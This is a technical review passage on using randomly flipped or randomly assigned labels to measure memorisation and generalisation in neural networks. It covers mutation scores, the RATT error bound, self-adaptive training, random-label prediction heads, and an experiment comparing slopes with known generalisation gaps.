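The mutation score m is the training accuracy on the original labels minus a penalty for memorising flips. A learner that recovers the true rule disagrees with every wrong original label, so both of its models have an accuracy of 1 − ρ on the original labels. On the flipped labels its accuracy equals the noise ceiling, which is what we would expect from a model that ignored the flips. The penalty is zero and

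m = 1 − ρ.

A pure memoriser reproduces the original labels whether they are right or wrong, so it still scores 1 − 2η + 2η². The two learners tie when ρ = 2η(1 − η). At the usual flip rate of 0.2, the memoriser scores higher if more than 32% of the original labels are wrong.

| Flip rate η | Score of a pure memoriser | Natural noise rate at which the true rule only ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
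| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

A noise rate of 32% would be extreme for spam labels, though human judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better may come closer to it. But the score becomes hard to interpret at much lower rates. A learner that finds the true rule fails the example threshold of 0.8 when more than 20% of the labels are wrong, and at ρ = 0.25 it scores only seven points higher than the memoriser.

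The published experiments on Mutation Validation do not test the effect of existing label noise. Zhang and colleagues included artificial datasets with "0.2 noise", but an SVM reached 97% cross-validation accuracy on one of them, which would be practically impossible if a fifth of the labels were random errors. The noise probably shifted the data points instead, as the noise setting does in the software library that supplied the datasets.

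### Estimating the noise and the memorisation together

A training accuracy of 85% could mean that 15% of the labels are wrong and the model memorised none of them, or that 30% are wrong and it memorised half. Flipping some labels can help distinguish these cases. The calculation below is illustrative, not a published method.

Suppose the model predicts every correct label and memorises a fixed share a of the wrong ones, whether they are original mistakes or flips. Its training accuracy is then

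1 − (1 − a)(ρ + η − 2ρη).

Let D be the shortfall from 100% when η = 0, and K the size of the slope. Then D = (1 − a)ρ and K = (1 − a)(1 − 2ρ). Adding 2D to K cancels the terms in ρ, so

1 − a = K + 2D and ρ = D / (K + 2D).

If a model scores 85% on the original labels and 81% after the tester flips a fifth of them, then D = 0.15 and K = 0.04/0.2 = 0.20. This gives 1 − a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, so 30% of the original labels are wrong and the model has memorised half of those. The estimates are fairly sensitive to error in the slope. A measured drop of three points instead of four would have given ρ = 0.33 and a = 0.55. If a model scores 100% at every flip rate, D and K are both zero, so a = 1 and the calculation cannot determine ρ.

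The same assumptions also explain the tie between the two learners. If the memorised share is the same in both training runs, the mutation score is

m = 1 − ρ + a[ρ − 2η(1 − η)].

Each additional wrong label the learner memorises lowers the score when ρ is below 2η(1 − η), because the bracket is then negative, and raises it when ρ is above that value.

### Where the calculation fails

The test can miss systematic labelling mistakes. In the example of 100 points on a line, suppose an annotator has labelled points 51 to 60 as 0 by mistake. The threshold learner moves its cut to just after point 60 and scores 100%, and its accuracy falls by about one percentage point for each 1% of labels flipped. A tenth of the original labels are wrong, but the calculation still gives a = 0 and ρ = 0 because the learner has learned the annotator's rule rather than memorised individual labels.

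Human mistakes are often partly systematic. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares human labels for CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise at the same rate, and reports that networks fitted the human mistakes more easily. It attributes this to people's tendency to mislabel images that are misleading. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, and the model learns 80% of these natural mistakes but memorises only half of the tester's flips. D is then 0.06 and K is 0.29, so the estimate of ρ is 0.15, half its true value.

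A model that is too simple for the rule causes the opposite error. Suppose every label is correct, but the model can get only 85% of them right and ignores the flips. Then D = 0.15 and K = 0.70. The calculation correctly gives a = 0, but it also gives a label noise rate of ρ = 0.15 when the true rate is 0, because it can't distinguish the model's errors from wrong labels. A tester could try a more flexible learner to see if the errors disappear, but they might disappear because the new learner memorises more.

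The memorised share, a, may also change with the flip rate, since a network with limited capacity or training time may memorise a few wrong labels but not many. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and a falls from 0.8 on the original labels to 0.6 at η = 0.2. The calculation then estimates ρ as 0.04 and a as 0.54, which is lower than the true a in either run. If a is constant, the accuracy–noise curve is a straight line, so a clear bend at a third flip rate would be a warning that a is changing.

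The tester can avoid this last problem by using one flip rate and scoring the flipped and unflipped examples separately. Let U be the share of unflipped labels that the model reproduces and F the share of flipped ones. Under the same assumptions, U = 1 − (1 − a)ρ and F = ρ + (1 − ρ)a, so

a = U + F − 1 and ρ = (1 − U)/(1 − a).

In the example with ρ = 0.3 and a = 0.5, U is 0.85 and F is 0.65. F is higher than a because 30% of the flips corrected a mistake. Even a learner that memorises nothing reproduces a share ρ of the flipped labels, so a tester who reads F alone will overestimate memorisation. This version of the test still gives misleading results when the labelling mistakes are systematic or the model is too simple.

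Published methods can estimate the noise rate without flipping any labels. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) train several networks on the noisy data and score each example by how often they predict its given label, averaged over the networks and over the course of training. Correctly labelled examples tend to score higher because all the networks learn them early, whereas each network learns the wrongly labelled ones late and at a different time. The method fits two overlapping distributions to the scores and counts the examples in the lower group as noise. It needs neither clean validation data nor a prior estimate of the noise rate, but it relies on networks learning correct labels first.

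### Patterns first, wrong labels later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise. They also trained 100 networks from different starting points for a single pass over the data. With real data, nearly all the networks classified many of the examples correctly and nearly all got many others wrong, which suggests that some simple patterns explain the easy ones. With noise, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly.

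The usual explanation, which *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) summarises, is that examples of the same class push the weights in similar directions, while wrong labels push in conflicting ones. Among 100 similar emails with 20 wrong labels, the 80 correctly labelled emails outweigh the other 20, so the net push is towards the right answer. Once the network predicts the 80 well, they contribute little to further weight updates, and the 20 start to dominate. A theoretical analysis, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), similarly describes memorisation gradually overtaking the real signal on mislabelled examples.

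*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures when multilayer perceptrons memorise wrong labels. After five passes over the data, the network predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples when 20% of the labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were. At that point, it reproduced no more than 3% of the wrong labels at any noise rate, and its training accuracy was close to the noise ceiling. Memorisation began at around 10 to 12 passes, and after 200 passes the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy was highest between the third and sixth passes.

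The same architecture would therefore appear to resist label noise after five passes through the training data but to memorise it after 200. In a two-class problem with clean original labels and a flip rate of 0.2, memorising 3% of the flipped labels would give a mutation score of 0.99, while memorising 97% would give 0.69.

Networks don't always learn patterns before they memorise wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones in the first passes. The gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. The networks used full-batch training, in which each update uses the whole training set, and the paper argues that a wrong label can then receive a larger training signal than a correct one. A three-layer network on MNIST behaved similarly early in full-batch training. Stopping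 early might not prevent such networks from memorising wrong labels, so a tester should measure when memorisation starts.

### Language models

Most of the recent evidence suggests that language models also learn the pattern before they memorise the noise. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines models trained on reasoning problems, such as addition, some of which were labelled with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled problems, although they had never seen those correct answers in training. They then memorised the wrong labels, and by the end they reproduced nearly all of them while still solving nearly all the clean training problems and validation problems, so memorising the noise had done little harm to their performance on new problems.

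*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work on fine-tuning BERT, a language model often used for classification. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In that earlier work, the model first fitted the data, then settled, and finally memorised the noise. The review also cites a finding that, at noise rates of 20% to 60%, methods that train only a small number of weights, such as LoRA adapters, are generally less affected by wrong labels than full fine-tuning.

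*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A LoRA adapter of rank r changes a d-by-k table of weights using about r(d + k) trained numbers. The paper proves that such an adapter cannot memorise every possible labelling once the number of examples exceeds a limit on the order of r(d + k − r). It also proves that gradient descent learns clean patterns before noisy labels, with the changeover depending on the noise rate and the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, the limit is about 65,000 examples, ignoring constants. Many fine-tuning datasets have only a few thousand examples, so the limit does not rule out memorising them. Even above the limit, the proof shows only that some labellings cannot be memorised, and the adapter could still memorise many individual mistakes.

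### Stopping rules and regularisation

The test has to use the learner's own stopping rule. This is simple if the rule is a fixed number of passes, but a rule such as "stop when training accuracy reaches 99%" can make the runs on clean and flipped labels very different in length. Training might stop after a few passes on clean labels, but with 20% of the labels flipped, it continues until the learner has memorised nearly all the flips.

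A developer without held-out data also needs some way to decide when to stop training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) uses changes in how well the model fits the training set to choose a stopping point, because a model that starts to fit mislabelled examples also begins to forget training examples it had already learned. Shwartz and colleagues found that agreement between separately trained networks fell when test accuracy fell, which makes agreement another possible signal, but the link disappeared when the networks did not overfit.

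Regularisation can change the reading much as stopping early does. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and with random ones, using different kinds and strengths of regularisation. Dropout was the most effective single method for reducing the fit to random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real ones, and adding training on deliberately altered images worked better still. In the 2016 experiments, however, an ImageNet network with weight decay and dropout still fitted 91% of random labels. Arpit and colleagues argue that regularisation controls how quickly a network memorises, which could explain the difference, since a network that resists random labels in a short run may still fit them in a longer one.

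If a network memorises, a smaller one will not necessarily predict better. When Arpit and colleagues added noise examples to MNIST, networks needed more hidden units to reach their best validation accuracy than on clean data. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise with less interference to what it learns from the real examples. They found no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10, so the effect may depend on the task.

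### Self-adaptive training

Early stopping prevents memorisation but can also end training before the network has learned the harder parts of the real pattern. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, tried to avoid this by letting the network correct its own training labels. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels redrawn, they noticed that the network's predictions became more accurate than the labels it was learning from, and at their peak were correct for about 80% of the training images.

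The method first trains the network normally for 60 passes. It then gives each example a target t, a list of class probabilities initially set to the example's given label. On every later pass, it replaces t with 0.9t + 0.1p, where p is the network's current prediction. It also weights each example by the largest probability in t, so uncertain examples count for less.

Suppose an email has the wrong label "spam" and the network keeps giving "spam" a probability of 0.05. The target probability of "spam" starts at 1 and falls to 0.905 after one update and 0.46 after eight. From then on, the network learns mainly from the corrected label. If the network had already memorised the mistake, it would give "spam" a high probability and the method would leave the wrong label in place, so the length of the first stage matters.

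With this method, training accuracy on the noisy labels levelled off near the share of clean labels instead of approaching 100%. At 40% noise, a standard image network reached 92.6% test accuracy with the method and 81.8% with ordinary training and early stopping. At 80% noise, the figures were 78.6% and 61.0%. The method did worse than ordinary training only in networks about a tenth of the standard size, whose predictions were too inaccurate to use for correcting labels.

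If all the labels are random, the predictions have no pattern to amplify. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* reports a training accuracy of 10.2% on fully random CIFAR-10 labels, barely above chance. The targets for every image drifted towards a probability of one tenth for each class. The paper also notes that the number of labels the method changes gives some indication of the noise rate in a real dataset.

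But self-adaptive training can treat a rare class as noise. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* also describes training on images of aeroplanes and cars, with 9, 24 or 99 aeroplanes for every car. Self-adaptive training performed about as well as ordinary training until it began correcting labels. Its accuracy on cars then fell as it relabelled cars as aeroplanes. The fall was drastic at the ratios of 24 and 99 to one.

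## Training on random and real labels in the same run

The tests described so far need a separate training run on scrambled labels. RATT instead adds randomly labelled examples to the real training set and uses the model's fit to both kinds of label to calculate an upper bound on its error on new data. The random-label prediction head is an extra output layer trained to predict a random label for each training example while the rest of the network learns the real ones.

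### The RATT bound

In *RATT* ("Randomly Assign, Train and Track"), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) start with n labelled examples and a smaller number, m, of unlabelled ones from the same distribution. They give each unlabelled example a random label, train the learner on both sets together, and record its error on each.

Let e be the trained model's error on the real labels and r its error on the random ones. For two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

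true error ≤ e + 1 − 2r + (√2 r + 2 + m/2n) √(log(4/δ) / m).

If the model has not fitted the random labels, it gets about half of them wrong. Then r is about 0.5, 1 − 2r is close to zero, and the true error cannot be much higher than e. If the model has memorised every random label, r = 0 and the limit on the true error is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

If e is 0.05 and r is 0.45, the limit before the sampling term is 0.05 + 1 − 0.90 = 0.15. With 10,000 labelled examples, 2,000 unlabelled ones and 95% confidence, the sampling term adds about 0.13, so the true error is at most 0.28. With ten times as many examples of both kinds, the sampling term would be 0.04 and the limit 0.19.

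True labels for the 2,000 extra examples would be much more useful than random ones, because the tester could then use the examples as a held-out set with a margin of only 2.7 points. RATT suits problems where inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, such as drug discovery, and Garg and colleagues do not propose it as a general replacement for held-out data. The bound does not apply if the labelled compounds were hand-picked, because the unlabelled ones then come from a different distribution.

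The term 1 − 2r has the same form as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, but the model must also fit the real labels, and training can stop early. The term can therefore be close to 0 even for a network that could fit any labelling. Garg and colleagues prove that 1 − 2r can exceed the complexity only by a sampling error, and conclude that their bound is never looser than one based on Rademacher complexity. This is true of the main terms, but the whole bound can be looser because its sampling term can be larger. In the example it is 0.13, compared with 0.04 in the Rademacher bound for 10,000 examples.

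### Why the bound holds

With two classes, about half of the extra examples' random labels are correct by chance and the rest are wrong. If we knew the true labels, we could tell which are which. A prediction that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so a model's error on new mislabelled examples, measured against the wrong labels, is 1 minus its true error.

The main step is to show that the model's error on the mislabelled training examples is no higher than on new mislabelled examples, apart from sampling error. Suppose the learner always finds the model with the fewest training errors in its class. Let f* be the best model in the class for a mixture that keeps the correctly labelled examples but replaces the mislabelled ones with the whole distribution they came from. Because f* does not depend on which mislabelled examples are in the training set, its error on those examples is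 about the same as on new ones.

The trained model does at least as well as f* on the training set, and f* does at least as well as the trained model on the mixture. The trained model's error is therefore no higher on the training set than on the mixture, apart from sampling error. The correctly labelled examples are the same in both, so any difference has to come from the mislabelled ones. This gives

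true error ≤ 1 − (error on the mislabelled training examples).

The tester doesn't know which random labels are wrong, but r is roughly the average of the model's errors on the correct half and the wrong half. The correct half comes from the same distribution as the real-labelled examples, and the learner has no way to tell them apart, so its error there is about e. The error on the wrong half is therefore about 2r − e, and

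true error ≤ 1 − (2r − e) = e + 1 − 2r.

In the example, 2r − e is 0.85, so the model reproduced 15% of the wrong labels it trained on. It should choose the wrong class at most that often on new examples, because it has had no chance to memorise wrong labels for them.

### Which learners the proof covers

This proof covers learners that choose the model with the fewest training errors from a fixed class, but finding that model usually takes too much computation. The proof still holds if the learner also penalises complexity, provided the tester sets the penalty's strength without looking at the data.

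Garg and colleagues also prove a version for linear models trained by gradient descent on squared error. It requires that removing one training example changes the error on new data by no more than β/n on average, for some constant β. The sampling term in this version depends on 1/δ instead of log(1/δ), so with β = 1 it would be about 0.33 in the example instead of 0.13. The result extends to very wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training, because these behave like linear models.

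For ordinary deep networks, the argument depends mainly on the assumption that, after training, the model's error on mislabelled training examples is no higher than its error on new mislabelled ones, allowing for sampling error. Garg and colleagues consider this uncontroversial late in training, when networks can fit every label. For the early stages, they cite evidence that deep networks learn much like linear models.

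The assumption is plausible but could fail for a pretrained model. If the "unlabelled" examples come from a public dataset, the model may have memorised their true labels in pretraining. It would then tend to predict those labels instead of the random ones without having learned a rule that works on new examples, and the limit on its error could be far too low.

With k classes, the main part of the bound becomes e + (k − 1) − kr. Each extra percentage point of random labels that the model fits raises the bound by k percentage points, or ten points with ten classes.

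### RATT in experiments

To simulate unlabelled data, Garg and colleagues removed the labels from part of each training set. In the main experiments, the randomly labelled set was a fifth the size of the labelled one. When they fine-tuned BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the bound implied an accuracy of at least 79.8%, and the test accuracy was 88.04%. The same model could reach 92.45% without the random labels, so adding them lowered accuracy by about four points.

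The table gives their results for ten-class image datasets. ResNet is a widely used type of convolutional network.

| Dataset and network | Minimum accuracy before the sampling term | Minimum accuracy after it | Test accuracy | Best test accuracy without random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% |
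| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

The predictions that Garg and colleagues call tight leave out the sampling term, which lowers the predicted minimum accuracy by another 30.7 points at 90% confidence. With that term included, the guarantee for the CIFAR-10 perceptron is less than eight points better than guessing. The predictions without it are still useful as estimates, since test accuracy did not fall below the predicted minimum in any of the experiments.

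The method depends on stopping before the network memorises the random labels. When a wide network was trained on a two-class version of MNIST until it fitted every label, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero and the random labels also reduced its accuracy on new images. With early stopping or weight decay, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the actual accuracy, and the random labels had almost no effect on accuracy on new images. Networks usually learn the main pattern before memorising random labels, so the guarantee is informative for part of the training.

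If a tester chooses the stopping point by checking the bound after every pass through the data, they must divide δ by the number of passes to keep the stated confidence. With 100 passes, this would raise the sampling term in the earlier example from 0.13 to 0.18. The bound also covers only the model whose training data included the random labels. Retraining without them would probably give a more accurate model, but the bound would not apply to it.

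### Keeping random labels out of the final model

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses unlabelled data to bound a network's error without adding random labels. The method trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, that has a good error bound, then measures how often its predictions differ from the network's on unlabelled examples. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 10% of new inputs and the two disagree on at most 6%, the network is wrong on at most 16%. This works even if the network has memorised its entire training set.

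Bazinet and colleagues' best limit for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84% was 17.36% at 99% confidence. RATT's limit for a ResNet on the same dataset was 54.3% at 90% confidence, though that network also had a higher test error. Bazinet and colleagues got their best result from a surrogate trained on a random part of the labelled data and tested on the rest. The guarantee therefore still relied on held-out labels, but only the surrogate had to be trained without them. Their next best type of surrogate gave a limit of 28.13%.

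Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, use random labels only in trial updates that they then discard. At each stage of training, they update a copy of the network once on a small batch of randomly labelled examples and record how much its loss on that batch falls. They call the average of these falls up to that point the network's susceptibility. The examples can be unlabelled data or training examples with their labels removed.

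Across a range of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that a network reproduced. Networks with low susceptibility and high training accuracy had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, close to the 77.9% for networks selected with full knowledge of which labels were wrong. Unlike RATT, susceptibility does not give a bound on the error.

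*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes a related method from privacy research that leaves the training data unaltered and measures how much a trained model reveals about its training labels. The auditor draws an alternative label for each example and tests whether an attacker with access to the model can tell it from the real one. The results matched those of methods that alter the training data, but the auditor needs a source of realistic alternative labels.

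### An extra output layer for random labels

Becker and Risse introduced the random-label prediction head in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024). They and two colleagues simplified it in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. A classification network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer predicts a class from them. The head is an additional layer that receives the same features. Each example gets a fixed random label before training, and the head learns to predict it.

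If the head assigns probability q to an example's random label, its loss on that example is −log q. This loss updates only the head's weights, so the tester can follow the score during normal training without using extra data or changing the features or the real classifier.

Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 90 passes. Training and test accuracy began to diverge at around pass 20, and the head's accuracy started to rise slightly earlier. By the end, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, while guessing among the 100,000 possible labels would have got 0.001% right. The 2024 experiments used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. The head's accuracy there kept rising after the network had nearly reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels.

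Using more random labels makes guessing harder, but also makes the head larger, because it needs a set of weights for each label. As the number of labels rose, the score fell, then rose until it levelled off. Becker and colleagues chose numbers large enough that the head would not limit the measurement much, 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 100,000 for ImageNet. Giving every ImageNet image its own label produced a higher score but took a great deal of computation. Even with only ten possible labels, a head with a large hidden layer could predict the labels of many more images. The 70% is therefore not the share of ImageNet that the network memorised, and scores are comparable only between heads of the same design.

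### What the head measures

A low score early in training could mean that the network has memorised little, or just that the head has not trained for long enough. To find out which, Becker and colleagues saved the network after every pass, froze its features, and trained a new head on each copy. The new heads also scored low on the early copies, and on an untrained network they could not fit the labels at all. Some of what the head needs must therefore develop in the features during training.

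This does not establish that the features contain memorised examples. The transformer produces 768 features per image, so a head with 100,000 labels has about 77 million weights and can store a lot of information itself. Training may also make the features better at telling images apart, including ones the network has never seen. To test this, one could freeze the features and train one head on random labels for the training images and another on random labels for the same number of new images. If both heads did equally well, the score would reflect how distinctive the features are, not what the network had memorised.

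Some evidence suggests that the score follows memorisation. With 10% of the ImageNet labels wrong, stronger weight decay, dropout and label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain targets) reduced both the head's accuracy and the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced. On CIFAR-100, wider networks had higher head scores and fitted more random labels when Becker and colleagues trained the whole network on them.

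But across CIFAR-100 images, the head's score had a correlation of only 0.08 with another measure of memorisation, which compares how often networks predict an example's real label when it is in the training set and when it is not. The correlation was this low even though repeated estimates of the head's score for each image agreed well. Becker and colleagues argue that the other measure reflects generalisation, because it depends on whether the remaining examples are enough to predict the left-out one. However, it is closer to the usual meaning of memorisation, which is predicting a label only because the example was in the training set. A network can have features that identify an image without needing them to predict its real class.

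### Penalising memorisation

The head can also be used to reduce memorisation. Becker and colleagues add a penalty of −log(1 − q), multiplied by a strength λ, to the training loss. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, probably by mistake, because without it the penalty would encourage the predictions it is meant to discourage.) The penalty is 0.7 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.99. It updates only the layers that produce the features, so the head is still trained to predict the random labels while those layers learn to make this harder.

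On ImageNet, the penalty raised the transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5% and lowered its training accuracy. Using ten heads with different random labels raised test accuracy further, to 69.2%. Becker and colleagues also tried giving every image a new random label on each pass, so that the head had nothing to memorise. The penalty then brought no improvement, which suggests that the earlier gain did not come from a side effect of the extra loss.

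On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered the test accuracy of a convolutional network and left its training accuracy unchanged. A vision transformer showed the same pattern, so the difference from ImageNet probably comes from the dataset rather than the type of network. Part of the harm came from test images that are near-copies of training images, because memorisation helps a network classify them. The penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset with those test images replaced.

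The penalty also moved memorisation within the network. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, heads on layers 10 to 12 became less accurate, but heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. The network seemed to turn details of individual images into class predictions at earlier layers. As noted in the 2024 paper, a single head would not detect such a shift. A low score at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a network trained with this penalty has memorised little.

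Penalising all 12 layers lowered the score at each layer's output but did not improve test accuracy, and extra heads inside the last four layers still detected some memorisation. The shift may not happen in every network. In RoBERTa, a language model trained to sort questions by topic, a penalty on the last layer lowered the scores at every layer but did not improve test accuracy either.

### When memorising helps

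Becker and colleagues suggest that the effect of memorisation depends on how well the training set covers the real pattern. A network that cannot memorise has to rely on what the examples of a class share. This is usually the real pattern when there are many examples, but a few examples may also share accidental features. If all five training photographs of a rare bird have a grey sky, the network might learn to look for the sky. A network that memorised the five birds individually could still recognise a new one that resembled any of them.

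They tested this by training on smaller parts of ImageNet. The penalty improved test accuracy only when the network had a large part of the dataset. The usual view of overfitting would predict a larger benefit with fewer images, because networks memorised more when they had fewer. The penalty also helped substantially when wrong labels were added, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

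In a version of ImageNet where some classes have very few images, the network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. This fits the hypothesis, but the penalty was ten times as strong as the best setting on the full dataset and may have removed useful features as well. Because the penalty generally makes it harder for the network to tell images apart, a fall in test accuracy does not prove that memorisation was helping.

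The theoretical case for memorisation comes from Vitaly Feldman's work on long-tailed data, in which many rare types of example together make up a substantial share of the whole. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) summarises his result that a learner must memorise the labels of rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error. The survey assumes that rare types make up perhaps 5% to 10% of the data, that the learner can't distinguish an unusual example from a mislabelled one, and that few labels are wrong.

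Suppose 8% of next month's emails belong to rare types that each appeared only once in the training set, and that the general patterns of spam don't help classify them. A filter that ignores the single examples gets about half of these emails right. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, a filter that memorises the examples gets about 95% right, which raises its overall accuracy by 0.08 × 0.45, or 3.6 percentage points. The gain would fall to 1.6 points with 30% of the labels wrong, and to zero with 50% wrong.

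In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue that memorising examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. They prove this for a linear model that learns the effects of many features, some of which appear only once in the training data. If the labels are exact, the model can combine almost all of the features it has seen, even if they never appeared together. If the labels contain random errors with variance σ², these errors add at most about σ²t to the expected squared error on a combination of t features that each appeared once.

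They also trained neural networks to add up the values of three handwritten characters. Most were MNIST digits, but some came from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. Each type of Omniglot character appeared exactly once in training. Networks that processed the characters separately and memorised the training set could correctly add up new combinations containing two Omniglot characters. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay stopped them from memorising, or if they processed all three characters as one image. The task is artificial, but it tests the benefit of memorising single examples more directly than the ImageNet penalty does, because each type of Omniglot character appeared only once.

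A randomised-label test would penalise a learner for this useful memorisation. The spam filter memorises the labels of its rare emails whether or not they have been flipped, so when a tester flips a fifth of all the labels, the filter reproduces the flipped ones among those emails. This lowers its mutation score, even though memorising the original labels made it more accurate on new email.

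## Does the signal track the real generalisation gap?

Memorising can be useful, so it is unclear how closely randomised-label tests follow the generalisation gap. The most direct check is to build networks with known gaps and run the test on them. Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner did this with 16 image networks in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*.

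### Sixteen networks with known gaps

The experiment used eight versions each of two convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10. The versions combined three choices: with or without regularisation, a smaller or larger network, and 45,000 or 5,000 training images. The regularised versions used weight decay, data augmentation, larger batches and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers), and the regularised VGG networks also used dropout. Each version's generalisation gap was measured using validation images.

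They then retrained every version from scratch with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the labels flipped, and calculated the slope of accuracy against noise. Their own variant scores the same retrained networks on the original labels. This reverses the meaning of the slope, which is now near 0 instead of 1 for a network that keeps to the true rule, and near 1 instead of 0 for one that memorises its training labels.

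| Version | VGG: gap | VGG: slope, flipped labels | VGG: slope, original labels | ResNet: gap | ResNet: slope, flipped labels | ResNet: slope, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised, smaller, 45,000 images | 7 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Regularised, larger, 45,000 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Unregularised, smaller, 45,000 | 29 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
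| Unregularised, larger, 45,000 | 23 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 17 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Regularised, smaller, 5,000 | 31 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 49 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Regularised, larger, 5,000 | 42 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unregularised, smaller, 5,000 | 46 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 44 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Unregularised, larger, 5,000 | 54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 46 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The test worked well at the extremes for ResNet. The version with the smallest gap, 7.7 points, had a flipped-label slope of 0.97, and the one with the largest, 49.6 points, had a slope of 0.0002. Across both types of network, every version with a slope below 0.15 had a gap of at least 17 points.

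A steep slope was much less informative. Seven networks had slopes above 0.9, and their gaps ranged from 7 to 42 points. Cutting the smaller regularised VGG's training set from 45,000 images to 5,000 raised its gap from 7 to 31 points, but it also raised the slope slightly, from 0.94 to 1.08. With 5,000 images, the larger regularised VGG had a slope of 0.99 and a gap of 42 points, so a tester who relied on the slope would have approved both networks at that training size.

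A likely explanation is that a network can generalise badly without memorising individual labels. With 5,000 images there are only about 500 per class, and patterns that hold for those 500 may not hold for new photographs. Regularisation can discourage a network from fitting a label that conflicts with similar images, but it cannot add the variety that a small training set lacks. Dropout may explain why the VGG networks resisted fitting the flipped labels and the ResNets did not. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not test this interpretation.

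The slopes on the original labels suggest that resistance is only part of the explanation. If the two regularised VGGs with 5,000 images had learned the rule and ignored the flips, their accuracy on the original labels would have stayed high. Instead it fell about as fast as a memoriser's, with slopes of 0.91 and 1.03. If a network gets every unflipped label right and predicts either the original or the flipped label for the other examples, its accuracies on the noisy and original labels add up to 2 − η, so the two slopes add up to 1. For these VGGs the slopes add up to about 2, so the networks almost certainly got many of the unflipped examples wrong as well. Noisy labels seem to have disrupted their training, which produced the same slope on the noisy labels as ignoring the flips would have.

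### Slopes above 1

The larger unregularised VGG trained on 45,000 images had the steepest slope, at 1.42. A network that ignored every flipped label would have a slope of only 1, so a slope well above 1 means that the network fitted fewer of the correct labels as the noise increased.

A single failed run can push the slope well above 1. Suppose a learner ignores the flips at rates up to 40%, then learns nothing at 50% and scores 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Its slope is 1.57. A learner that memorises everything up to 40% and then fails at 50% has a slope of 1.29. The unregularised VGGs used a very low fixed learning rate and no batch normalisation, so some runs on noisy labels may well have failed. If a steeper slope always counted as better, the network with the steepest slope would rank first among the eight VGGs despite its gap of 23 points. A tester who sees a slope well above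 1 should check the accuracy of each run before interpreting the slope.

### Scoring the original labels

Pavlitskaya and colleagues consider their variant an improvement, partly because it can work with a single flip rate. In their results, a low slope on the original labels reliably indicated a small gap, though only three networks had slopes below 0.5. All three had gaps of 12 points or less. The other 13 had slopes between 0.87 and 1.09 and gaps from 8 to 54 points, so a high slope was almost useless for predicting the gap. A regularised VGG had the steepest slope but a gap of only 10 points.

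The two slopes ranked networks about equally well. Among the 56 pairs of networks of the same type, choosing by the flipped-label slope picked out the network with the smaller gap in 41 pairs, and choosing by the original-label slope did so in 39. Random guessing would be right in 28 on average.

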